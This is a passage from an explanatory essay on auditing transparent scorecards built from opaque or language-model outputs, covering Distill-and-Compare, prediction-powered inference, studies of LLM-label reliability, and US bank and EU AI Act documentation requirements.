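The two properties need different kinds of evidence. Causal faithfulness follows largely from the design. The score is a sum, so each concept's share is exact even if the concepts are misnamed. Semantic faithfulness depends on the labels, and therefore on Mistral and the rest of Atlas. Guide Labs adds terms to the training objective to keep each variable close to its labels and the residual small, but these terms can only be as good as the labels. The company doesn't claim that people can understand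 the whole model, and the large network that computes the concept scores remains opaque.

Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages that resemble its output. Guide Labs says this measures similarity, not influence, so a retrieved passage may have had no effect on the output. The account of how Atlas works is more helpful for tracing origins, because readers can at least learn from it which model wrote the original tags.

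### Machine-scored inputs in a scorecard

The lender could apply LaBo's approach to text instead of pictures. Suppose applicants write a short letter about their work, and a language model scores each letter from 0 to 1 for "stable employment". The lender then fits a scorecard to these scores and to real repayment records. No opaque model produced or altered those records, and anyone can read the scorecard's weights.

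Suppose stable employment is really worth 20 points. Half of the applicants have it, half live in postal area B, and the two are unrelated. The language model scores letters from area A correctly but scores everyone in area B 0.3 too low, perhaps because people there write in a different style. A least-squares fit then awards 18.3 points for a full score on stable employment, and residents of area B lose 0.3 × 18.3 = 5.5 points. The scorecard has no row for postal area, so a regulator reading it would not see this penalty.

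If the lender included postal area, the fitted model would give 20 points for stable employment and *add* 6 for living in area B, exactly cancelling the language model's error. Every applicant would get the right total, although a reader might accuse the lender of favouring area B. Leaving out a sensitive input can therefore prevent the real outcomes from correcting an error related to it.

Random errors do more harm in an input than in labels, where they mostly average out. They shrink the input's weight, and more data doesn't fix this. Suppose the language model gives only yes-or-no answers and is wrong about one applicant in ten, at random. The 20 points for stable employment would become 16. For something that applies to only one applicant in 20, such as a recent bankruptcy, most of the people it flags would be false alarms, and a true effect of 20 points would appear as about 6. The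 weights of other inputs correlated with bankruptcy would also be wrong, because they would include some of the missing effect.

Imputed values, such as missing incomes that the lender's network fills in from address and occupation, behave differently. If its estimates are right on average for each kind of applicant, and income is all that matters for repayment, the scorecard's weight for income will be right on average as well. (People who leave the income question blank may earn less than their neighbours, in which case the estimates are too high and this no longer holds.)

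Even if the weight is right, the scores can be unfair to individuals. Suppose two people in the same occupation each earn $54,000 and leave the income question blank. The network estimates $60,000 for the one in area A and $48,000 for the one in area B. At one point per $2,000, their scores differ by 6 points. The scorecard shows this as a difference in income, but the two earn the same and differ only in address.

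Both applicants could correct the estimate with a payslip. Someone in area B with a stable job could show an employment contract, have their score changed from 0.7 to 1, and get the 5.5 points back without knowing why the language model marked them down. This requires the lender to show people their concept scores and estimated values as well as their points, and to accept corrections. It also works only for inputs that a document can verify. If the language model scored letters for "financial responsibility", an applicant would have no document to prove the score wrong.

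## How can an auditor find the opaque model's influence?

A student inherits its teacher's systematic errors, so an auditor can train a student and use what it inherits as evidence. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) audited four risk scores this way, including COMPAS. The audits needed only a table of past cases with the inputs, the opaque model's score and the real outcome. They didn't require querying the opaque model, which companies seldom let outsiders do freely.

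### Two models of the same cases

The auditor fits two transparent models to the same cases, using the same inputs. The mimic model learns to predict the opaque model's scores, which makes it a student in the usual sense. The outcome model learns to predict what really happened. Both are additive, so each input makes its own contribution:

prediction = base + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *h* is a curve that the auditor can plot, showing for example how risk changes with age. Tan and colleagues build the curves from many shallow trees and sometimes add terms for pairs of inputs. Because the contributions simply add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's:

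difference at age 19 = mimic model's *h*(19) − outcome model's *h*(19).

A positive difference suggests that the opaque model rates 19-year-olds as riskier than their outcomes justify. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare, since they may test different inputs in a different order.

Some differences will be due to chance. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues train both models many times on different random parts of the data and measure how much the curves vary. This gives a 95 percent confidence interval,

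difference ± 1.96 × √(variance of mimic + variance of outcome − 2 × covariance).

The covariance matters because both models learn from the same people, so some of the noise affects both curves and cancels out. The method tends to overestimate the noise, which makes false alarms less likely. But each interval covers only one value of an input, so an auditor who checks fifty ages may still find a difference at one or two of them by chance.

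The opaque score may also rise unevenly with risk. On a Chicago police score of up to 500 points, real risk hardly changed with the score below 350 but rose steeply above it. In such cases, Tan and colleagues first calibrate the score, rescaling it so that it rises linearly with the log-odds of the outcome.

### Tests on scores with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the person's clothing. They used the formula to score 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic model on all 40 available inputs. The mimic recovered all three weights and gave every other input a weight of zero. This was an easy test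 because the formula is itself additive.

The Chicago police score rates how likely someone is to be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. It was a harder test because Tan and colleagues didn't know the form of the model behind it. The police released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight of them. Given all 16, the mimic model used those eight and not the rest, which included race and sex. This result is therefore better evidence that the method can identify which inputs an opaque model uses. The outcome model did use the other eight to some extent, so they carried information about shootings that the police score left out.

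The mimic model's inputs deliberately include race and gender, even if the opaque model doesn't use them. Without those columns, any bias would spread across correlated inputs such as income and education, where it is harder to see.

### What the comparison found in COMPAS

For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used ProPublica's records from Broward County. The mimic and outcome models gave nearly the same curve for the number of earlier offences, which is some reassurance that the mimic represents COMPAS properly. They differed on three other inputs:

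| Input | Mimic model compared with outcome model |
|---|---|
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70; low risk at 18 and 19, where the outcome model's risk was highest; different again above 70 |
| Race | More risk for black defendants, less for white defendants |
| Gender | More risk for women, less for men |

Tan and colleagues treat these differences as leads to investigate. Some groups were small, with 3 percent of the defendants aged 18 to 20 and 0.5 percent (about 35 people at most) over 70. Women made up 19 percent.

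COMPAS may also be too simple to represent the risk of very young defendants. In the data, the effect of being very young depended strongly on gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. A formula that can't combine inputs this way couldn't lower its risk estimate for some 18-year-olds without lowering it for all of them. The result for this age group also fits badly with the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, in which the score falls with age, starting with the youngest defendants.

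The difference for race has two possible weaknesses. Tan and colleagues point out that the outcomes may reflect discrimination against black Americans, in which case the true difference could be larger. Rudin and colleagues objected that race may stand in for an input missing from ProPublica's data.

### A test for missing inputs

Tan and colleagues offer a way to check whether the audit data lack a feature that the opaque model uses. Suppose COMPAS uses a question about drug use, drug use predicts arrests, and the audit data don't include it. The mimic model will misjudge the COMPAS scores of heavy drug users, and the outcome model will misjudge their risk of arrest. Because both models will make large errors on the same people, the test measures whether their errors are correlated.

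For COMPAS, the 95 percent interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the Chicago score, the weapon formula and LendingClub's ratings, it was never above 0.03. Tan and colleagues conclude that the COMPAS data probably lack important inputs.

No model trained to mimic COMPAS, not even a random forest, predicted its scores with a typical error much below 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 people who had scores but no recorded outcomes reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on just 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. A shortage of training cases therefore can't be the main cause of the error.

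Still, a correlation of about 0.1 is weak, and it could arise without any missing input if both models predict middling cases least accurately. The test also can't detect an input that the opaque model uses but that is unrelated to the outcome, because leaving it out makes only the mimic model less accurate. That may be the worst kind of hidden input for an applicant. The only warning would be that even a flexible mimic model couldn't reproduce the scores.

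### Finding the lender's six points

The lender's scorecard already mimics the network, so an auditor only has to fit a second scorecard of the same form to the real outcomes of the same borrowers.

In the earlier case, borrowers in both postal areas have a 10 percent risk, but the network predicts 16 percent in area B. The mimic's coefficient for area B is 0.06, and the outcome model's is about zero. With 1,000 borrowers in each area, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the coefficients would be about 3.4 to 8.6 percentage points, so the auditor could rule out chance. With 100 in each area, the interval would be about −2.3 to 14.3 points, which includes zero, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

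If people in area B really had defaulted more often, the outcome model would have penalised area B too.

Calibrating the score would be a mistake here. If postal area were the only input, everyone with a score of 16 percent would live in area B, and 10 percent of them would default. Calibration would change 16 percent to 10 percent and remove the error before the auditor could find it. The network's outputs are already probabilities, so the auditor can compare them with outcomes directly.

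An additive comparison can also misplace an error, as when the additive student spread a penalty for short credit histories in area B to other applicants. Adding terms for pairs of inputs can locate such an error. In LendingClub's data, Tan and colleagues found that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later loans. This pattern was much stronger in the loan outcomes than in LendingClub's ratings, possibly because the company was slow to update its model.

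### When the outcomes are no guide

The method depends on the quality of the recorded outcomes, and refused applicants have none, so the comparison covers only accepted borrowers. The network might be right about accepted applicants in area B but wrong about refused ones. Approving a few applicants at random, as Monedo did, would fill this gap.

Biased outcomes can hide an error completely. Suppose borrowers in both areas pay equally well, but the lender records a default after 30 days in area B and after 90 days in area A. If that raised the recorded default rate in area B from 10 to 16 percent, both models would have a coefficient of 0.06. The auditor would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that the network had introduced no error.

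The same happens if the network supplied some of the "outcomes". If it had filled in the results for refused applicants, as in the LendingClub example, the supposed outcome model would have a coefficient of about 0.05, and only 0.01 of the 0.06 would show up. The network can also affect real outcomes. If the lender charges people more because the network rates them as risky, the higher payments may cause some of them to default.

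The comparison also does not reveal errors in inputs that a machine has computed. If a language model scores applicants in area B too low for "stable employment", both scorecards use the same faulty scores. An auditor has to check the scores directly to find that error.

### Correcting machine labels with a checked sample

Checking every case would defeat the purpose of using a machine, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose a language model reads all the applicants' letters and labels 30 percent of them as describing irregular work. Experts then read 500 letters chosen at random. In this sample, the machine labels give 31 percent and the experts' labels give 26 percent, so the machine's rate is 5 points too high. The corrected rate is

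30 + (26 − 31) = 25 percent.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI). *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals for such estimates without assuming anything about the model that made the labels. The method also works for regression coefficients. According to *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026), survey statisticians have used the same formula for averages since the 1970s.

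The corrected figure is more precise than the experts' 26 percent if the machine is usually right. Suppose the machine's labels differ from the experts' on 9 percent of the sample, with 7 percent labelled "irregular" only by the machine and 2 percent only by the experts. If there are many more letters than the 500 in the sample, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the experts' labels alone. Without the machine, the experts would have to read about 1,100 letters to match that precision.

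If the machine and the experts disagreed on 25 percent of the letters, the corrected estimate would be slightly less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone. A refinement multiplies the machine's part of the formula by a number λ, close to 1 for good machine labels and close to 0 for poor ones. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as using only the experts' labels.

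Mozer warns that a single correction for everyone doesn't fix a comparison between groups. The network in the earlier example is right about area A and 6 points too high in area B. If half the borrowers live in each area, its average error is 3 points. Subtracting 3 points from both areas gives 7 and 13 percent. The overall rate is now correct, but the gap is still 6 points, and checking more cases would not reduce it. The auditor has to estimate the error separately in each area or correct the regression itself.

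Design-based supervised learning does the latter by correcting the labels one by one:

corrected label = machine label + (expert label − machine label) / chance of being checked,

where the second term applies only to checked cases. If experts check one letter in 20, each error they find counts 20 times, to represent the errors in letters they didn't read. The auditor can then run the usual regression on the corrected labels. In tests on political texts by *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), the choice of language model reversed the sign of a coefficient in one study. The correction brought the estimates to within about 0.02 of those from expert labels, although they were imprecise when experts had checked few texts.

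Not every correction is reliable. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) compared prediction-powered inference with an earlier approach that models the relationship between predicted and true values, and found that the earlier approach gave valid results only under very strong assumptions. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to label 5 to 10 percent of the texts. But precision depends mainly on how many texts they label, so 5 percent is plenty for 100,000 letters but far too little for 1,000.

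### How often do uncorrected labels change a conclusion?

Social scientists now often use language models to label texts and then run regressions on the labels, much as the lender fits a scorecard to its network's predictions. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often conclusions based on these labels differ from those based on human labels. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

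In the table, false effects are a percentage of the hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference. Missed and reversed effects are percentages of the hypotheses for which human labels showed a significant difference. The overall rate is half the sum of these three percentages.

| Source of labels | False effects (%) | Missed effects (%) | Reversed effects (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
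| GPT-4o | 26 | 32 | 4 | 31 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26 | 59 | 16 | 50 |
| Random labels | 8 | 93 | 4 | 53 |

Even the labels from GPT-4o, which did best, led to a wrong conclusion in almost a third of cases. Some of these errors occur because statistical significance has a strict cutoff, so a tiny change in the data can move a borderline result across it. Errors were most common near the cutoff, but they also occurred far from it.

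Baumann and colleagues could choose among the models and a handful of prompts to produce a significant effect for 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed none. A lender with several networks could likewise pick the one whose scorecard looks best.

Corrections reduced the false effects but made real ones harder to find. With 100 human labels, one method brought the rate of false effects down to the intended 5 percent. But corrections raised the rate of missed and reversed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and machine labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels gave the lowest overall error, about 20 percent. A corrected analysis that finds no penalty for area B may therefore be too imprecise to detect one.

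Newer models may do better than those in this study. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared how 13 models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with one another was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. The models disagreed with one another mostly on texts that divided the students. The students had no training for the tasks, so experienced coders might have agreed more.

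These results suggest that the expert is not always right when a machine and an expert disagree. Clearer instructions may help more than extra checking. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task. They propose reporting a range for texts that remain ambiguous. If 21 percent of letters clearly described irregular work and another 8 percent could be read either way, the auditor would report 21 to 29 percent.

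A regression can give wrong results even when average agreement is good, because the remaining disagreements may be concentrated in one group. Baumann and colleagues found that tasks on which people agreed well were no less prone to wrong conclusions. Many researchers also do little validation. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) found 50 measurement tasks that used language models in 27 papers from leading journals. The papers reported no validation for eight of the tasks, and one check covered only 50 posts from a data set of 68,000.

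### Changing the teacher or leaving it out

An auditor without expert labels can still see how much a result depends on the choice of teacher. *Benchmark Illusion* did this by having eight language models relabel the texts from two published studies. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that broadcasts credited officials with good economic news more often than they blamed officials for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite.

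A more accurate teacher can produce a more biased estimate. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.0, labels that were 85 percent accurate with random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. Two sets of labels that were about 94 percent accurate, but whose errors differed between the groups being compared, gave 0.37 and 1.43.

If several networks produce very different coefficients for area B, the lender shouldn't present any one of them as a fact about borrowers. Agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the networks may share an error. In the literacy study, all eight models' estimates of the effect were positive but below the human figure, so averaging them would not have closed the gap.

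The auditor can also refit the scorecard without the data that the opaque model made. In the LendingClub example, this means keeping only the borrowers with real outcomes, about 53,000 of them. The coefficient for area B would fall from about 0.05 to about zero, with a standard error of roughly 0.003 if the borrowers were split evenly between the areas.

A change in the coefficient shows that it depends on the model-made data, but doesn't prove that the data are wrong. Refused applicants in area B might be riskier than accepted ones. If the coefficient stays the same, the network may still have influenced it by deciding who got a loan. To check model-made inputs, the auditor can replace the estimates with documented values, such as incomes from payslips, for a sample of people and refit the scorecard.

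### What access each check needs

| Check | What the auditor needs from the teacher | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Distill-and-Compare | Stored scores | Real outcomes for the same people |
| Correction with a checked sample | Labels for all cases | Expert labels or real outcomes for a random sample |
| Several teachers | Labels for the cases | Other models and the original inputs |
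| Refitting without model-made data | Nothing | A record of which data the model made |

None of these checks requires the teacher's weights, so a company can allow all of them and still keep its network secret. By contrast, residual-as-teacher requires someone to retrain the network. But stored scores are useful only if they are genuine, and a company could alter them just as it could alter its answers in a fairness audit.

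Sometimes an auditor doesn't know whether a model had a teacher. *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) describes a test for language models that an auditor can use when they suspect a particular teacher. The auditor puts the same questions to both models and calculates how strong the evidence of distillation is. This requires query access to the teacher and either the suspected student's text or the probabilities it assigns to each next word. A scorecard with a few dozen point values may contain too little information for such a test, in which case its auditor has to rely on the lender's records.

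## What do audit rules require to be recorded?

An auditor can refit a scorecard without its model-made data only if the auditor can tell which data the model made. A label of 0.16 can't be a recorded outcome, because a borrower either defaults or repays. But if the lender uses a cutoff to turn the network's predictions into zeros and ones, they look the same as real outcomes, and the auditor needs a written record to tell them apart. Bank guidance, the EU's AI Act and the laws on explaining decisions all require or recommend some disclosure, but only some of them would lead an auditor to the network.

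### American bank guidance before and after April 2026

For fifteen years American bank supervisors worked from SR 11-7, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In it, the two agencies told banks to identify, justify and document any data proxies carefully. A network's prediction of default is a proxy for a real default, so a bank that followed this advice would have documented and justified the substitution. The agencies also recommended evaluating how one model's results affect other models that use them as inputs.

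On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which contains neither recommendation.

The agencies' guidance addresses data in more general terms. Input quality is one of the factors that determine a model's risk. Testing may include assessing data quality and relevance, and validation includes documenting key assumptions and the selection of data. The agencies also mention dependencies among models and reliance on common data as risks that a bank should assess across all its models together. A thorough validator would take this to include who or what labelled the applicants, but a less thorough one could write that the scorecard was trained on 390,000 applications without mentioning the network.

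The guidance is better at exposing the network's error than at revealing that the network labelled the training data. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. If the bank broke the results down by area, this comparison would show that accepted borrowers in area B default less often than the scorecard predicts. But the guidance also allows banks to support a model's design by benchmarking it against other models. If the bank chose the network as its benchmark, the scorecard would agree with it because the scorecard was trained on the network's labels.

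Banks also commonly keep an inventory of models under development or in use. If the scorecard is a surrogate for the network, the network is still in use and belongs in the inventory, but if the scorecard has replaced it, the network may no longer be listed.

The agencies are most specific about products that a bank buys, which can include data and parameter values as well as complete models. Sound practice includes understanding the design of a vendor's model and the data behind it. A bank that bought its scorecard would therefore have good reason to ask how the vendor labelled the applicants, although the agencies acknowledge that vendors may withhold their data and methods.

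SR 26-2 states that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

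### Does the guidance cover language-model labels?

SR 26-2 may not cover scorecards. The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and deterministic rule-based processes that have no such theory behind their design or use.

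The better reading is that a fitted scorecard counts as a model, because analysts derive its points by logistic regression and statistical theory therefore underlies its design. A bank could argue otherwise, since applying a scorecard is simple arithmetic and the same entries always give the same total. It could point to the word "complex", which was not in the 2011 definition.

The agencies also exclude generative AI from the guidance, calling it novel and rapidly evolving. Suppose a language model reads applicants' letters and labels each applicant as a good or bad risk, and the bank fits a scorecard to those labels. The guidance covers the scorecard, so a validator can question the labels as part of its development data. But the principles on validation and monitoring don't apply to the language model, and the agencies leave its controls to the bank's own governance.

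If an ordinary neural network had supplied the same labels, it would itself have counted as a model, and sound practice would have included validating it. A bank that switches to a generative teacher therefore has fewer recommended checks, although the scorecard looks the same.

The gap is even wider if a bank asks a language model to write ten lending rules and adopts them unchanged. The rules are deterministic and arguably have no statistical theory behind them, so they could fall under one exclusion and the language model under the other. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

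### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its data requirements are more detailed. They apply to high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. They cover a scorecard only if it qualifies as an AI system, which the Act defines partly by its capability to infer. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* examines whether scorecards have that capability. If the lender's scorecard qualifies, the lender is its provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it into service.

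The European Commission's *Article 10*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the current text on training data. Providers need data-governance practices that cover a list of subjects, and each of the ways in which a network can shape training data falls under at least one of them:

| What the network did | Relevant subject in Article 10 |
|---|---|
| Supplied labels | Data preparation, including annotation and labelling |
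| Generated rows | The origin of the data |
| Filled in or computed features | Data preparation, including "enrichment" |
| Chose which inputs to use | Design choices |
| Determined which rows to keep | Data gaps, and biases that arise when outputs influence later inputs |

Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This is the most useful requirement for an auditor. A column headed "default" is supposed to show who defaulted, but for refused applicants it contains a network's predictions. A provider that took the requirement seriously would have to record this difference.

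The European Commission's *Annex IV*, from the same guide, requires the technical documentation to describe where the training data came from, how the provider obtained and selected them, and the labelling procedures. The documentation must also describe any use of third-party pre-trained systems or tools during development. A lender that used a commercial language model for labelling would have to mention it under this third-party requirement. A network built in-house would be covered only by the general description of "methods and steps" and the labelling procedures.

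An auditor who read documentation of this kind would probably learn that a model had labelled the data. But neither text distinguishes human labels from machine labels, and several entries apply only "where relevant". A provider could describe its labelling as automated without giving the network's error rate or marking which rows the network labelled. If a language model writes the rules directly, there may be no training data to describe. For systems developed without training a model, Article 10 applies only to the test data.

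The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. aai-institute's *Data documentation*, an engineering guide to the Act, notes that organisations using a high-risk system should also receive information about its data sets. Loan applicants are not among the intended recipients of either the documentation or the data set information.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030. A private lender that introduced its scorecard in November 2027 could therefore use it for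 years without producing any of these records.

The same regulation lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, complete the documentation on a simplified form. The Commission designs the form, so what it includes will determine how much a small lender has to disclose about labelling.

It also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model or tool "used or integrated in" that system to agree in writing on what information and access the provider needs. Companies that neglect this duty can be fined. The duty clearly covers a bought score that serves as an input, but it is less clear that a network is "used in" a scorecard when it only labelled the training data.

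### The public summary of training data

One part of the Act does require companies to publish the names of teacher models, but it applies only to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, so it doesn't cover the lender's scorecard. The requirement could still help an auditor trace the history of a language model that labelled the lender's applicants.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has an entry for synthetic data, which companies must complete if they trained a model directly on another model's outputs, including by distillation. They must name any general-purpose models on the market that they used and link to those models' summaries where possible, so a reader could trace a chain of teacher models from one summary to the next. For other models, including the company's own, they must provide information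 such as a general description of those models' training data, if they know it and rights holders may need it.

The entry excludes AI that cleans or enriches data, for example by writing descriptions of images. This makes some cases hard to classify, such as the concept labels that Guide Labs' Atlas system produced for training Steerling-8B. They could count as enrichment, which needs no disclosure, or as another model's outputs used directly for training, which must be disclosed. If the company behind a general-purpose model treated such labels as enrichment, its summary could omit the model whose labels defined every concept.

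A reader also wouldn't learn how much of the data came from a teacher model. Companies report the total amount of text only in broad ranges, such as 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and don't have to disclose how much came from each source.

The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce it with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

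Early compliance was poor. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a Microsoft document that resembled the template. They scored all five on up to 242 points of detail, giving more weight to the important ones. The table shows the five documents' transparency scores, which cover clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness.

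| Model | Synthetic and other data (%) | Whole summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100 | 93 |
| Bielik v3 11B | 100 | 88 |
| Bria 3.2 | 100 | 87 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 60 | 83 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 9 | 33 |

SmolLM3's score of 60 overstates the gap in its disclosure, because its developer, Hugging Face, left out the field for models on the market but put the information in the next field, where an auditor could still find it. A score of 100 does not prove full disclosure. A company that answers "no" to the question about synthetic data has nothing more to fill in, and Blankvoort and colleagues scored the documents without access to the training data. All of these results predate the AI Office's power to impose fines.

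California also has a disclosure law for generative AI. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), published under that law, says that some of the company's own data sets were "generated using synthetic distilled data". An auditor can learn from this that a teacher model was used, but not which one.

### Do the scorecard's points explain the decision?

People who receive a decision have separate rights to an explanation. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed indicated very good credit. The explanation evidently did not match the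 assessment behind the refusal.

The court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

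A surrogate can easily fail this test. In the earlier example, the network approves homeowners according to house prices in their area, but the surrogate uses the value of their own house. A lender relying on the surrogate might tell a refused applicant that a more valuable house would have led to approval, when the network would still have refused them. The lender could still use the surrogate to find possible explanations if it tested each one by changing the applicant's data and running the network again. An explanation that passed would be true of the network, even if the surrogate was wrong elsewhere.

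If the scorecard makes the decisions, its points are the procedure actually applied. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving the customer the data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which that value stays the same. The Court of Justice later required less, but a lender could provide everything the expert proposed by giving applicants the scorecard with their rows marked.

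The Austrian court also asked whether people must receive "information on the origin of the parameters or input variables", which is close to transparency of origin. The Court of Justice answered this together with several other questions and didn't mention origin. Its answer concerns how a company uses someone's data to reach a result, which fits running a scorecard better than training one. A later court could interpret it more broadly. For now, an applicant can probably find out that living in area B lowered their score by 20 points, but not that this number came from a network.

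Applicants have a stronger position when a model has generated one of their inputs. The right of access lets people check the personal data a company holds about them, and under the judgment, this includes data the company generated itself. Someone whose income the network had estimated could ask for that figure and have it corrected.

The court also limited when companies can use trade secrets to refuse an explanation. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law. A regulator could therefore examine a secret teacher model if a court accepted that it was relevant to the explanation.

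The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require American lenders to explain refusals. An adverse-action notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell applicants that they can ask for them. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A notice based on the surrogate above would not meet this requirement, because it would name the applicant's house when the network had used the area. If the lender used a replacement scorecard instead, the notice would be accurate if it named the factors that lost the applicant the most points, although using some of those factors might break other laws.

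The commentary adds that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A correct notice could therefore list postal area as a reason without mentioning the network.

Machine-scored inputs are a harder case. If a language model gives lower scores to letters from area B, an applicant with a stable job could receive a notice that gives "employment" as a reason. The scorecard did use a column with that name, but the column contained the language model's rating of the applicant's letter. "Automated assessment of your letter about your work" would be more accurate and would give the applicant a better idea of what to challenge.

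### Datasheets and provenance standards

Some voluntary formats come closer to what an auditor needs. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, a list of questions for the creators of a data set to answer. Annex IV of the AI Act mentions datasheets by name, and *TechOps* (2025), which offers documentation templates for the Act, cites the proposal as earlier work. One question is whether the data were observed directly, reported by people or inferred from other data, such as a model's guess at someone's age. Another is whether anyone verified the inferred data. Honest answers would reveal the network, but answers given once for the whole data set would not identify the affected rows.

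PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, can record more detail in machine-readable form. It links each piece of data to the activity that produced it and to the person, organisation or software responsible. A lender could use it to record which version of its network produced a column of labels, and from which file.

But voluntary records are often missing. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It found that only 44.2 percent of models had a model card, the standard short description of a model. Existing documentation often departed from established guidelines.

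### What a record of model-made data should contain

An auditor would need more than the teacher's name. The example below assumes that the lender had the same numbers of accepted and refused applicants as LendingClub had in 2012, and that the network labeled every refused applicant.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| A mark on every value that a model made or changed | Labels for 337,277 refused applicants; the other 53,367 are real outcomes |
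| The model's name, version and owner | Default network, version 3, built in-house |
| The data it learned from, including any teacher of its own | Repayment records of accepted borrowers; no teacher |
| What its output represents, and any conversion | Predicted probability of default; no cutoff |
| The share of model-made values in each group | 86 percent in both postal areas |
| Rows or inputs that a model removed | None after application; an earlier version screened applicants |
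| A random sample checked against outcomes or expert labels | 6,700 loans; the network's error is 6 points higher in area B than in area A, with a standard error of 0.7 |
| The student's role | Replacement; the network's scores remain on file |
| The result without the model-made data | Coefficient for area B falls from 0.05 to about zero |

The marks on individual values matter most, because an auditor can't work out several of the other entries without them. They are also easy to store, since the lender needs only one extra column for each column a model has affected. But someone has to add them when the model produces the data.

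When a language model produces the labels, the record should include the exact prompt and settings, because a prompt can leak the answer into the labels. LLaVA's prompt may have done this in the study by Debole and colleagues.

Annex IV already covers labelling procedures and provenance, and most of these entries would fit under those headings. The Commission could add the entries to the simplified form for smaller companies.

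The lender could print the last entry on the scorecard. In this example, the scorecard would list a deduction of about 13 points for area B, next to the deduction of zero based on real outcomes alone. Applicants still couldn't tell which figure was right, but they would know that the 13 points depend on a network's predictions about people who never received a loan.

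## When does a transparent model launder an assumption?

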